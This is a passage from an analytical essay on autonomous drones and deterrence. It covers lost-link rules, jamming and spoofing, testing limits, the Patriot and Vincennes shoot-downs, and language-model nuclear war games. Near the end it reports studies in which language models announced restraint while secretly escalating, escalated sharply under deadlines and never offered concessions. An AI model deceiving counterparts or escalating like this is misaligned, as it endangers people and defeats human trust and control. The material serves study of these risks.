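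Their reasoning depends on what reassures an ally. *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, a response to another article by the same two scholars, describes reassurance as a product of resolve and capability. If the two are literally multiplied, a lot of one can't make up for having almost none of the other. For example, a small garrison with 0.9 for resolve and 0.1 for capability would score 0.09, while a strong force of machines with 0.5 for each would score 0.25. Soldiers who could die but not stop an invasion would then reassure an ally less than drones that could stop one, even though the soldiers show more commitment.

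Moving forces offshore is riskier than replacing people with machines. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani 2017) examines data since the Second World War and finds that deterrence fails more often for American allies when a larger share of American forces is near their territory but not on it. Forces on the ally's soil strengthen deterrence. Offshore forces can help in a crisis, but they leave a rival unsure whether the United States intends to help. This pattern may arise partly because the United States stations forces in the countries it cares about most, in which case some of the deterrence comes from that interest. Even so, the pattern is a reason to put uncrewed systems inside the allied country rather than on ships offshore.

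Basing drones on an ally's territory would also keep some people there, because the drones need technicians, guards, and crews to reload and launch them. An invader would have to attack the base to destroy the drones, and would probably kill some of these people. The ally would therefore get machines that make the invasion less likely to succeed, plus whatever tripwire effect a few hundred foreign personnel provide.

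A rival could still destroy patrolling drones one at a time without touching the base, and the ally might see its protector accept each loss. Machines are also easier to withdraw than a brigade with its families, schools and housing. Reiter finds that the United States tried to preserve its freedom of action in the Berlin crises, so an ally has some reason to ask for arrangements that would be slow and embarrassing to reverse, such as shared bases, joint crews and large stocks of ammunition on its territory.

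## What should a machine do when it loses contact with its commanders?

When machines replace crews at the front, the people who direct them work elsewhere and depend on a communications link. For most drones this is a radio signal that carries the pilot's commands to the drone and the camera's picture back. Commanders also need the link to stop or recall a machine. If the link fails, the machine can only follow instructions it already has, which define its lost-link behaviour.

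### How an enemy attacks the link

Jamming means broadcasting so much radio noise on a drone's frequencies that the drone can't pick out its pilot's signal. According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russia uses portable jammers to protect an area of roughly 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and larger jammers with their own generators to disrupt signals over much wider areas. A jammer beside the target has an advantage because radio signals weaken with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 200 metres from it, the pilot is 50 times as far away, so with transmitters of equal power, the pilot's signal arrives 2,500 times weaker than the noise.

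A communications link can also reveal where its users are. DroneXL (2026) reports that a Ukrainian cyber unit collected the positions of 2,420 Russian Starlink satellite internet terminals in one week and passed them to artillery and drone units. Forces News reports that Justin Bronk of RUSI, a British defence institute, connects a rise in Ukrainian drone operators' deaths with Russian attacks on their hiding places.

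Whoever runs a communications link can cut it. In early 2026 SpaceX, Starlink's owner, restricted the service in and around Ukraine to registered users, and TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk's Starlink Restrictions* describes the gaps this left in Russian communications. In October, a new limit on how fast a terminal could move without losing its connection disrupted Ukraine's use of Starshield, the military version of Starlink, overnight and without warning. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, some drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at a time. The drones kept flying, but slowing them down to stay connected made them easier for Russia to attack. Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, said the American government set such limits, while American officials denied ordering them.

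The main Starshield disruption lasted about a day, but AP's *What to know about Starshield and why its disruption rattled Ukraine's forces* (2026) cites a Ukrainian regimental commander who said that missions failed and his unit lost drones. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) cites soldiers who said that a speed cap of 160 kilometres per hour was still in force a month later. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that interceptor drones lost contact with their operators above that speed, so they could not catch Russia's jet-powered drones. A rival who expects such disruptions or limits will discount any defence that depends on the link.

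### How well drones work without a link

Ukraine and Russia have both responded by giving drones software that lets them finish an attack alone. The pilot selects a target on the screen, and the drone locks on to its image and keeps flying towards it even if contact is lost. Pavlov and Hunder (2025), in *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming*, quote a pilot who hit what appeared to be a tank 20 kilometres away and said he could not have done it without the software. Ukraine says a human must make any decision to strike.

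The published hit rates vary a good deal, partly because they come from different people.

| Drones | Share that hit | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Piloted by radio, most units, 2024 | 30 to 50% | A Ukrainian official |
| Piloted by radio, new pilots, 2024 | As low as 10% | The same official |
| Small, cheap drones piloted by radio, 2025 | 10 to 15% for most missions, 30 to 50% for highly skilled pilots | Front-line operators |
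| With autonomous navigation, 2025 | 70 to 80% | Interviews with officials and manufacturers |

The first two rows come from a Reuters report carried by The Christian Science Monitor, and the others from CSIS. CSIS also found that a unit with the software often needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. That fits the hit rates, since a 12 per cent chance of a hit means about eight attempts per hit.

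Surviving jamming probably accounts for only part of the improvement. Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025) cites an estimate that jamming brings down at least half of small attack drones before they reach their targets. Suppose it brings down exactly half, and 15 per cent of all the drones hit something. Then 30 per cent of those that escape jamming succeed, so removing the jamming would only double the hit rate. The rest of the rise to 70 or 80 per cent must have other causes. Software isn't affected by the two- or three-second delay in the pilot's picture, and it steers into a moving vehicle better than a novice does. Some of the rise may also reflect generous counting, because a hit can mean reaching a "reasonable radius" around the target. Developers claimed 80 per cent, but front-line commanders gave Euromaidan Press' source more mixed reports.

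The technology has spread quickly since then. According to Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, large-scale use began in 2025 for short-range drones and in 2026 for drones that attack supply convoys up to about 150 miles behind the front. Other units have kept the pilot but replaced the radio link with a fibre-optic cable that the drone trails. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%: Ukraine's National Guard rewired its drone war around cables*, reports that these drones now make up 70 per cent of those the National Guard uses, up from about 20 per cent. There is no radio signal to jam, and the pilot can still call off the attack. But the drone can fly only as far as its cable reaches, so fibre doesn't help a force that has to cross a sea.

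### The RAND tabletop experiment

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues at RAND compared remotely operated and fully autonomous vehicles in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), before the war in Ukraine made the problem so visible. They adapted a commercial tabletop game about a battle between company-sized American and Russian ground forces, each with roughly 100 to 200 soldiers. They added rules for robotic combat vehicles and the ways an enemy could interfere with them, including jamming. Participants played a baseline game and a game with AI.

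Compared with fully autonomous and crewed vehicles, remotely operated ones had disadvantages that opponents could easily exploit. Players used robotic vehicles for armed reconnaissance and often as bait. The researchers wrote the vulnerability to jamming into the rules, so two games can't show how large that weakness would be in a real battle. The games are better evidence of how soldiers would respond to it. Once players understood what the vehicles could and couldn't do, they changed how they used them. They also identified limitations that engineers would have to reduce before commanders were likely to accept a system.

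### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners have faced a similar problem for decades. Their weapons should always launch when a legitimate authority orders it, and never otherwise. In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, the political scientist Peter Feaver (2017) told American senators that measures which improve one side of this "always/never dilemma" can weaken the other.

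In the later Cold War, American nuclear weapons kept near possible battlefields had locks that made them unusable without the right code. The locks protect against theft and unauthorised use, but a unit that never receives the code can't fire. Feaver distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that fails "impotent", or can't be used when needed. An arsenal that could fail impotent under attack gives a rival a reason to strike first. Leaders can reduce this risk by delegating control of the weapons in advance, but then someone may use one without permission or by mistake. Arceneaux, who studies nuclear command, argues that delegating the ability to use nuclear weapons early in a crisis endangers stability.

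Commanders who let a conventional drone keep attacking after it loses contact are delegating this kind of authority on a small scale. One stray drone does far less harm than one stray nuclear weapon, but there may be thousands of drones. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of acting against its commanders' wishes, the chance that at least one of 100 does so is 63 per cent. Governments also spend enormous sums on nuclear communications, and they could hardly spend as much on communications for a drone they expect to lose.

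Some nuclear solutions carry over to drones. CSIS describes a Ukrainian targeting system, the VGI-9, that needs a PIN code before each mission, so an enemy who captures the drone can't use the targeting function. Because the crew enters the code before take-off, it interferes little with the "always" requirement that a weapon work when ordered. It is harder to stop a drone that is already on its way.

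### Four rules for a lost link

Suppose a defender sends 100 drones against an invasion fleet, and jamming cuts off 40 of them on the way. The two governments then agree to a ceasefire, and the defender sends a recall order that reaches only the 60 drones still in contact. The table shows what happens under four rules.

| What a drone does when it loses contact | Drones that attack if there is no recall | Drones that attack despite the recall |
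|---|---|---|
| Returns to base | 60 | 0 |
| Waits for contact | 60, plus any that regain contact in time | 0 |
| Continues against approved targets | 100 | 40 |
| Searches for new targets | Up to 100, even if the ships have moved | Up to 40, against targets nobody has individually approved |

Returning to base keeps the most control, but it lets the enemy shrink the attack by jamming. If the defender has 100 drones and needs 80 to stop the fleet, a rival who expects to cut off 40 will expect to succeed. If better jammers cut off 90, the rival would face only 10. General Dan Caine, the top American officer, says US forces must assume that enemies will jam them "across the spectrum" (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be 'hunted'*). A force that goes home when jammed would be a poor deterrent against such enemies. It might tempt a rival to open a crisis with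 jamming, which kills nobody and could remove much of the defence.

Waiting for contact to return keeps the option of attacking later. But drones that circle while they wait use up their batteries and are easy to shoot down, and 40 armed drones circling near a rival's border may look to the rival like an attack about to begin. The VGI-9 has a related cruise-control mode that holds a drone's height, speed and direction so that it can cross a jammed area and the pilot can take over again on the other side.

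If the drones continue against approved targets, jamming no longer reduces the attack, so denial is much stronger. The rival also has less reason to start jamming early, which helps crisis stability. How much control the owner gives up depends mainly on how long ago a person approved the target. A drone that locks on from 1 kilometre away at 100 kilometres per hour strikes 36 seconds later, and an artillery shell can also be beyond its crew's control for that long. A drone flying 240 kilometres at 150 kilometres per hour takes more than an hour and a half, so if a person last approved its target before launch, the war could have ended by the time it arrives. Hit rates from Ukraine mostly cover the short final approach, so they are good evidence for letting a machine finish an attack but much weaker evidence for letting it begin one alone.

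Searching for new targets is most useful against an enemy that moves. A drone sent to attack a ship's last known position achieves nothing if the ship has left. But when a drone picks its own targets, commanders no longer know what it will hit. Its software might mistake a truck carrying a nuclear missile for an ordinary fuel truck, and the enemy could take the strike for an attempt to destroy its nuclear arsenal.

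This option is still mostly in the future. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* finds that no one has fielded a drone that can do everything from planning its route to choosing how to strike, though Russia's V2U has come closest. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, likewise says drone autonomy still requires significant pilot involvement. But the component parts exist, and CSIS describes a Ukrainian company whose drones can be instructed to find and attack targets within a set zone without communications.

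### Ceasefires and trust

In the example, the rival sees 40 drones attack after a ceasefire has begun. It can't tell whether the drones lost contact or the defender broke its promise. A dishonest government could launch one last attack and blame the jamming.

Ceasefires are fragile even without this problem. In October 2026 President Trump declared an "energy ceasefire" between Russia and Ukraine, which neither side confirmed. Cook reports that no Ukrainian strikes on Russian refineries were recorded for several days, though Moscow disputed this. Ukraine said Russia had kept attacking, and it resumed its own strikes on 15 October. Lost drones did not cause that failure, but governments that can't agree whether attacks have stopped are unlikely to accept a technical explanation for 40 more attacks.

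The rival can affect whether the recall order gets through, because it controls the jammers. If it wants the ceasefire to hold, it can switch them off. But that would also help the defender attack, so the rival has to trust the defender to send the recall order. The rival could also deliberately leave the jammers on and use the resulting strikes as an excuse to resume fighting.

Doubts about recall can also weaken assurance before a war. In the first section's calculation, holding back was worth 10 to the rival, and good defences had reduced the value of attacking to zero. Suppose armed drones are on patrol during a crisis, and the rival sees a 10 per cent chance that some will attack by mistake and do 150 units of damage. Holding back is then worth 10 − 15 = −5, so attacking, at zero, looks better.

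Commanders could reduce this risk by programming drones to return if they lose contact in peacetime or a crisis, and to continue their mission only if war has already begun. Control would then be strictest when a mistake is most likely to start a war. But a rival planning an attack would jam communications before the order to change the setting could reach the drones. A rival with peaceful intentions would also have to trust the owner's claim about which setting was in use.

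### Expiry times and geographic limits

Designers can also let a drone continue without contact for a limited time. Suppose the 40 drones are spread evenly between 0 and 60 minutes from their targets when they lose contact. If their permission to attack expires after 30 minutes, about 20 attack and the rest turn back. The total attack is then 80 drones, which is just enough in the example, and the last stray strike comes within half an hour of losing contact. Governments could allow for such strikes by agreeing that the ceasefire starts an hour later.

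An enemy who knows the limit can wait for it to pass or use decoys to draw the drones off their route. Commanders can keep the limit secret, but then the enemy doesn't know when it can safely treat a ceasefire as complete.

A geographic limit keeps a drone from attacking outside a set area, such as the sea around the invasion fleet. The enemy can jam satellite navigation or send false signals that make the drone calculate the wrong position. With a false position, the drone might attack outside the area while its software places it inside.

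Ukraine's experience with guided rockets shows how unreliable satellite navigation can become. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports Ukrainian military data, given to RUSI researchers, on American GMLRS rockets, which combine satellite navigation with sensors that track the rocket's own movement. The share of rockets that hit their targets fell from nearly 70 per cent in 2022 to around 30 per cent in 2023–24, and often to about 8 per cent in 2025. Jamming played a significant part, though Russia also got better at shooting the rockets down. By contrast, Militarnyi's *Researchers* (2026) finds that Russian guided bombs became significantly more accurate in 2026 despite Ukrainian jamming.

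Euromaidan Press (2026) describes Ukrainian long-range drones that navigate another way, by working out their position from camera images. This makes a geographic limit harder to defeat with radio signals, but it needs visible landmarks, which the open sea lacks. A drone that can't establish its position should probably act as if it were outside the permitted area, but that would again let the enemy stop attacks by interfering with navigation.

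### Approved targets and backup links

A list of approved targets is most reliable when the targets can't move. A bridge will still be there in an hour, although refugees may be crossing it by then. To attack vehicles, a drone has to recognise the type of target from its camera. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can tell real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, according to Euromaidan Press, but Russia is working on countermeasures. An enemy might disguise a tank as a truck, or park it where a strike would kill civilians and embarrass the attacker.

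Hackers could also change the list. Defense One (2015) points out that to take over a remotely piloted aircraft, an enemy has to reproduce its controls, whereas with a more autonomous one the enemy needs only to alter the high-level instructions, which the aircraft then carries out itself.

Backup links make a drone less likely to lose contact in the first place. If each drone had three links, each with a 40 per cent chance of failing independently of the others, about 6 drones in the example would be cut off instead of 40. But links that look separate may share a weakness. One powerful jammer can block several radio frequencies, and Starlink would be a poor backup for Starshield because SpaceX provides both.

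Other relays can help maintain contact. CEPA, an American research institute, reports that Russian forces use radio bridges on the ground and that a Russian drone maker has proposed putting relays on cheap airships in the stratosphere. Each additional relay gives the enemy another transmitter to find or another way to send false commands.

A separate link used only for recall would be easier to protect than the pilot's video. The order can be very short, so a transmitter can repeat it slowly for minutes until it gets through noise that would ruin video. The drone only has to listen, which doesn't reveal its position. But an enemy who could forge the order could send all 100 drones home at once, so the message needs a secret code. An enemy who captures a drone may try to extract that code.

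Soldiers may also bypass these limits. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions from senior commanders give subordinates more incentive to find workarounds, which their superiors may not know about. A drone crew that keeps losing machines to an expiry timer could be tempted to lengthen it. The government would then be making promises to a rival about settings that its own units had changed.

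### Undersea vehicles

Most radio signals barely penetrate seawater, so an undersea vehicle is usually out of contact even when nobody is jamming it. To use a satellite link, it has to surface or raise an antenna, which may reveal its position. Sound travels much further than radio through water, but it carries little information and an enemy may hear it.

A rule to return when contact is lost would therefore keep such a vehicle from going anywhere. Commanders can instead have it check for orders at set times. A vehicle that checks every 12 hours and moves at 10 kilometres per hour could travel up to 120 kilometres before receiving a recall. More frequent checks deliver a recall sooner but make the vehicle easier to find.

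The danger is greatest if the vehicle is following a submarine that carries nuclear missiles. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) expect autonomy to enable conventional machines to shadow or attack such submarines. The machines' slow speed and limited range, which Johnson's sceptics pointed out, still make this difficult. If it became practical, a submarine captain could not tell whether a nearby machine was only watching, had permission to attack, or had had that permission withdrawn hours before. The captain's government might fear losing its second-strike capability even if the owner had already ordered the machine home.

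The owner could send unarmed vehicles to follow submarines and keep the weapons on ships or aircraft that stay in contact. This loses much of the military value, because the submarine may have moved on by the time a weapon arrives. If the vehicles are armed, the owner could limit them to an announced area near its own coast and make them shut down permanently after a few weeks. They would then resemble a minefield. Ships could avoid it, but an invasion fleet would still have to cross it, so the vehicles would keep much of their value for denial. However, the rival would have to trust that the limits are real, since it can't easily inspect a machine on the seabed.

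The dilemma is most severe for uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that a state might build them to make its second strike more secure. But the vehicles could be hacked or slip out of control. Crewed submarines also spend long periods out of contact, but the people aboard can question a strange order or notice that something is wrong. The safest rule for an uncrewed vehicle is to do nothing without a fresh, authenticated order. That guards against unauthorized launch, the "never" side of the dilemma, but the vehicle could not retaliate if an enemy's first strike destroyed the transmitters needed to send the order.

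## How predictable should autonomous forces be, and to whom?

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, divides control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict how it will behave, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it goes wrong. Commanders who can't contact a machine can't correct it, so their control depends on how well they predicted its behaviour before launch.

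A rival also needs to predict what the machine will do so that it knows which acts to avoid, but it can use the same predictions to plan how to beat the machine.

| | The rival can foresee the machine's behaviour | The rival cannot foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Its commanders can foresee it** | Threats and promises are clear, but the rival can plan around them | The machine can surprise an enemy in battle, but the rival may cross a line without knowing it |
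| **Its commanders cannot foresee it** | The rival has found a flaw that the owner missed | Neither side knows what might start a fight |

An enemy may know a machine's flaws better than its owner does, because it has every reason to keep looking for them.

### Fixed rules and adaptive software

A machine that follows a few fixed rules is easier to test, and its owner can explain it to a rival. The owner can state a rule such as "fire only at missiles heading for this ship" in one sentence, and engineers can check the software against thousands of recorded radar tracks. But an enemy that works out a rule can exploit it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. If drones attack any radar that switches on in a certain area, the enemy can put cheap transmitters on empty hills so that the drones are wasted on them. Fixed rules also fail in situations that their designers didn't foresee.

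Adaptive software, which learns from data or changes its behaviour with experience, can handle a wider range of situations, but its behaviour is harder to predict because nobody wrote its rules. Scharre describes a study of image-recognition networks that generally identified objects as well as people did, but also classified patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. People don't make that mistake, so a human supervisor would not expect it.

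Scharre objects to calling autonomous systems simply unpredictable, because they may behave as expected under most conditions, though nobody can say exactly where those conditions end. The harm from misjudging that limit depends on how much freedom the weapon has. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that someone has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for radars for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty sensor, the Harpy would have over thirty times as long to find a wrong target.

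### What 300 perfect tests prove

Suppose engineers test a drone 300 times and it never attacks the wrong target. A drone that fails 1 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing every test, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The tests therefore rule out failure rates above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but not lower ones. If 1,000 of these drones each fly one mission, about ten could still attack the wrong target.

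As a rule of thumb, a system that completes *n* trials without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3/*n*. To lower that limit to 1 in 10,000, engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure, and they might have to start again after a major software update.

Searching the software for errors doesn't remove the doubt either. According to figures Scharre cites, the software industry averages 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and rigorous testing has sometimes cut this to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. Even at the lowest rate, it would contain 2,000 errors, though many might never matter.

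The calculation also holds only if war resembles the tests, and an enemy will try to prevent that. Engineers can't test their drones against the enemy's real software, which is how the two swarms in the earlier example came to exchange fire. They can build an imitation from intelligence reports, but tests against it show only how the drones cope with a guess about the enemy. If each side's software has 20 modes, there are 400 combinations to test, and the enemy may keep its best mode hidden until the war.

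### Flaws that a whole fleet shares

Ten failures among 1,000 drones would be scattered if each drone failed independently. But drones with identical software share the same flaws, so thousands of them can make exactly the same mistake at the same time, which thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to do. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters, on the type's first deployment to the Pacific, lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line. Testing had not revealed the flaw, even though the crossing was foreseeable.

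Suppose a flaw appears only in atmospheric conditions that occur on one day in 100. If all 1,000 drones fly every day, they still average ten failures a day, but the failures all happen on the one day when every drone attacks the wrong target. Engineers who ran all 300 tests in one ordinary week would probably miss the flaw.

Shared flaws are especially bad for deterrence. A rival might accept that ten stray attacks were accidents, but 1,000 at once would look like the start of a war. A rival that discovered the flaw first could use it to disable the whole fleet, which would make a surprise attack more tempting.

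The owner could limit the damage by using four independently written programs, each in a quarter of the drones. A flaw in one program would then affect at most 250 drones. But engineers would have four programs to test, and commanders would have to learn how four kinds of drone behave.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Scharre reconstructs both cases, in which human and machine errors combined.

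In March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado jet as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. Friendly aircraft carry equipment that answers a coded radio challenge, but this safeguard also failed. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed very poorly in general, as it had in many training exercises. The battery could not fire without a person's approval, but the operator accepted the computer's classification and approved firing, and the Tornado's two crew members died.

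The Army then kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. On 2 April, a battery reported an incoming ballistic missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The operator switched the battery from standby to "ready" to prepare for an engagement, but because it was in automatic-fire mode, this caused it to fire. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators could not explain why the interceptor had homed in on that aircraft.

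In the Tornado case, having a person in the loop didn't help, because the operator relied on the computer's wrong classification. MIT Technology Review reports that the Patriot's screen shows the computer's conclusions as icons, which give an operator little reason to disagree. In the F/A-18 case, the operator had either forgotten the battery's mode or never known it, so even simple software did something unexpected. The Army's precaution after the first accident contributed to the second by making the switch to "ready" a routine step before an engagement.

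The Defense Science Board still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and destroyed at least eight. Their procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach that would suit a heavy missile attack. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile the Patriots engaged.

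With that ratio, a computer that recognises every enemy missile and mistakes only one friendly flight in 4,000 for a missile will still raise about as many false alarms as true ones. An operator who always trusts its alarms will be wrong about half of them. If the same computer faced 400 missiles and 400 friendly flights, almost every alarm would be real. Commanders therefore need to know what is flying nearby, as well as the computer's error rate, to judge how far to trust it.

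The Board recommended giving operators more control, which would help only if they could use it. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

### The USS Vincennes

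The American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's combat system provided accurate data but the crew misreported them.

The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. An operator detected an identification code that the crew associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground, because his equipment stayed focused on the airport for almost 90 seconds after the airliner had left. The crew labelled the airliner an F-14 and sent warnings. Its pilot didn't answer, probably because he wasn't listening to that frequency.

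About three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat, the captain decided to fire. In the last half-minute or so, he heard that the aircraft was descending towards his ship, but recordings from Aegis, the ship's combat system, show that it was climbing the whole time and had reached about 13,000 feet.

Navy medical experts suggested that the false reports resulted from "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they expect. The officer who passed the reports to the captain could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him. The investigation concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that the altitude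 would have been decisive, because the aircraft had come from a military airfield, was heading for the ship and had ignored warnings.

Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* instead says that the computer had changed the airliner's track number and given the old one to an American jet that really was descending, so the captain received accurate information about the wrong aircraft. The official investigation had ruled out a mix-up between tracks that the ships shared over their data link. In either case, the captain didn't get the airliner's correct altitude, which the ship's large screens couldn't show. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

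A fully automatic ship might not have spared the airliner, because Aegis could not identify types of aircraft. Its data would have shown an unidentified aircraft that was climbing, coming closer and not answering, and whether it fired would have depended on the rules people had given it.

### Too much trust and too little

Horowitz expects users' trust in a new military technology to pass through three stages. In the first, which he illustrates with the Patriot shoot-downs, they trust it more than they should. He also cites an experiment in which people who monitored a system with a highly but not perfectly reliable automated aid did worse than those who had no aid. They missed events that the aid didn't flag and followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

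Users who become disappointed with a technology trust it too little, even as it improves. During the American Civil War, leading Union generals distrusted breech-loading and repeating rifles that already worked well, and the delay in adopting them probably hurt their army. In a more recent survey, soldiers who call in air support preferred crewed aircraft to drones with identical capabilities. With enough knowledge and experience, users' trust comes to match what the technology can do, which Horowitz calls calibration.

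Trusting drones too much or too little weakens deterrence. Too much trust makes accidental escalation more likely. Too little may lead commanders to keep their drones on the ground in a crisis, and a rival that expects this will think its attack more likely to succeed. The rival can also misjudge the drones. If it overrates them, they will deter it until they first perform badly in public.

Horowitz presents the stages as a simplified model, and an accident can send users back to distrust. Frequent software updates also mean that a crew with two years' experience with a drone may have only two weeks' experience with its current software, so the crew's trust may always lag behind the software. He also thinks a little too much distrust can be useful when detecting a nuclear attack, because it encourages people to look for errors.

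### Can software recognise restraint?

Predictability also matters for de-escalation, because a rival that backs down needs to know that the machine will respond. A weapon with fixed rules can respond only to the signs of restraint that its designers included. If they programmed it to hold fire when a ship turns away, a captain who knows the rule can calm the situation by turning. But if he switches off his radar instead, the weapon may carry on as before, or its software may classify the ship as more suspicious.

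More flexible software might understand a wider range of signals, but it can also misread them or send baffling ones, like the single-destroyer blockade in the RAND war game. The most detailed recent evidence comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), three of these models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, each side announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement.

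The models often treated restraint as weakness. In games without a deadline, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually kept its promises of restraint. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, GPT-5.2 escalated sharply and won six of eight. Its opponents had often predicted more restraint because of its past behaviour. As with the testing problem, a good record under one set of conditions was a poor guide to what the model would do under another.

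Payne's program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only the side that had made the choice. These accidents happened in 86 per cent of the games, and opponents could not tell them from deliberate escalation. People might have done no better with the same information. More worryingly, no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when losing.

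### How much do language-model war games show?

A language model that plays a president in a game is very different from the software that steers a drone. These games are more relevant to AI that advises commanders, but even there it is hard to know how far to trust their results.

In an earlier study, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, play a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon on American ships. The weapon then misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the teams had to plan a response. Three OpenAI models, all now obsolete, simulated teams playing the same game.

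The models broadly resembled the experts. GPT-3.5, the oldest, chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. But the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their simulated discussions had little real disagreement. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the models would be a poor guide to how a particular rival leader might act.

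The study also raises a concern about trust, because it found no evidence that the experts adjusted theirs to the AI weapon's quality. Some teams read that the weapon was highly accurate and others that it was not, and the briefings also varied how well its crew had trained. Neither difference significantly affected what the teams recommended, though with only 48 teams, the study could have missed a modest effect.

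Models can also give different answers to the same question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 151 scenarios, varying the country and wording and asking every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. On questions about escalation, a model's five answers all matched only 43 per cent of the time. Some of this variation was to be expected, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options and used a setting that allows some randomness. But a commander who asks an AI adviser only once would not know that asking again might produce different advice.

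The share of answers involving nuclear threats or use also varied by model, from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for Zhipu's GLM. Seven of the eight models chose these options most often when advising North Korea. An intelligence service that tests a rival's model by asking it to advise its own country may therefore be misled.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysts League and Dawson (2026) argue that earlier results may reflect the design of the games. They had AI players run two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The players avoided war when they set their own goals, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, nuclear strikes followed.

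League and Dawson ran each version only a few times. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a list, so comparing their results with Payne's doesn't establish what causes escalation. League and Dawson propose running a few hundred games with one model and one scenario, varying the goals and the format of the moves separately. Repeating a badly designed game won't remove its bias, however. Researchers also can't check the results against a real nuclear war, because no two nuclear powers have fought one.

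If League and Dawson are right, commanders can make an AI adviser more restrained by giving it different goals. That would help its owner but not a rival, who can buy the same model but can't see its instructions.

### Keeping a rival guessing

Some strategists think that a rival's uncertainty can be useful. A rival that doesn't know exactly what would trigger a response may avoid provocations it would otherwise risk. Schelling wrote about the advantages of seeming a little irrational, and President Richard Nixon hoped that opponents would think him capable of anything, an approach known as the madman theory.

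Suppose a rival can take over disputed waters in ten steps, and the defender's drones will attack at one of them. The attack inflicts a loss of 60 on the rival and ends its advance, but the rival keeps what it has gained. The defender can either announce that the drones will attack at the sixth step or keep the step secret, so that the rival thinks all ten are equally likely.

| Value of each step to the rival | Line announced at the sixth step | Line kept secret |
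|---|---|---|
| 5 | Takes five steps, with no fighting | Takes no steps |
| 10 | Takes five steps, with no fighting | Takes up to four steps, with a 40 per cent chance of fighting |

When the line is secret, the first step carries a 10 per cent chance of losing 60, an expected loss of 6. A rival that values each step at 5 therefore stays where it is, while one that values each step at 10 goes ahead. The expected loss rises with each step and reaches 10 at the fifth, so the second rival has no reason to go beyond the fourth. Secrecy keeps the less ambitious rival from moving at all, but it holds the more ambitious one back by only one step and creates a 40 per cent chance of fighting.

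Secrecy does more harm when the rival thinks the drones might attack even if it does nothing, because the rival then has a reason to attack first.

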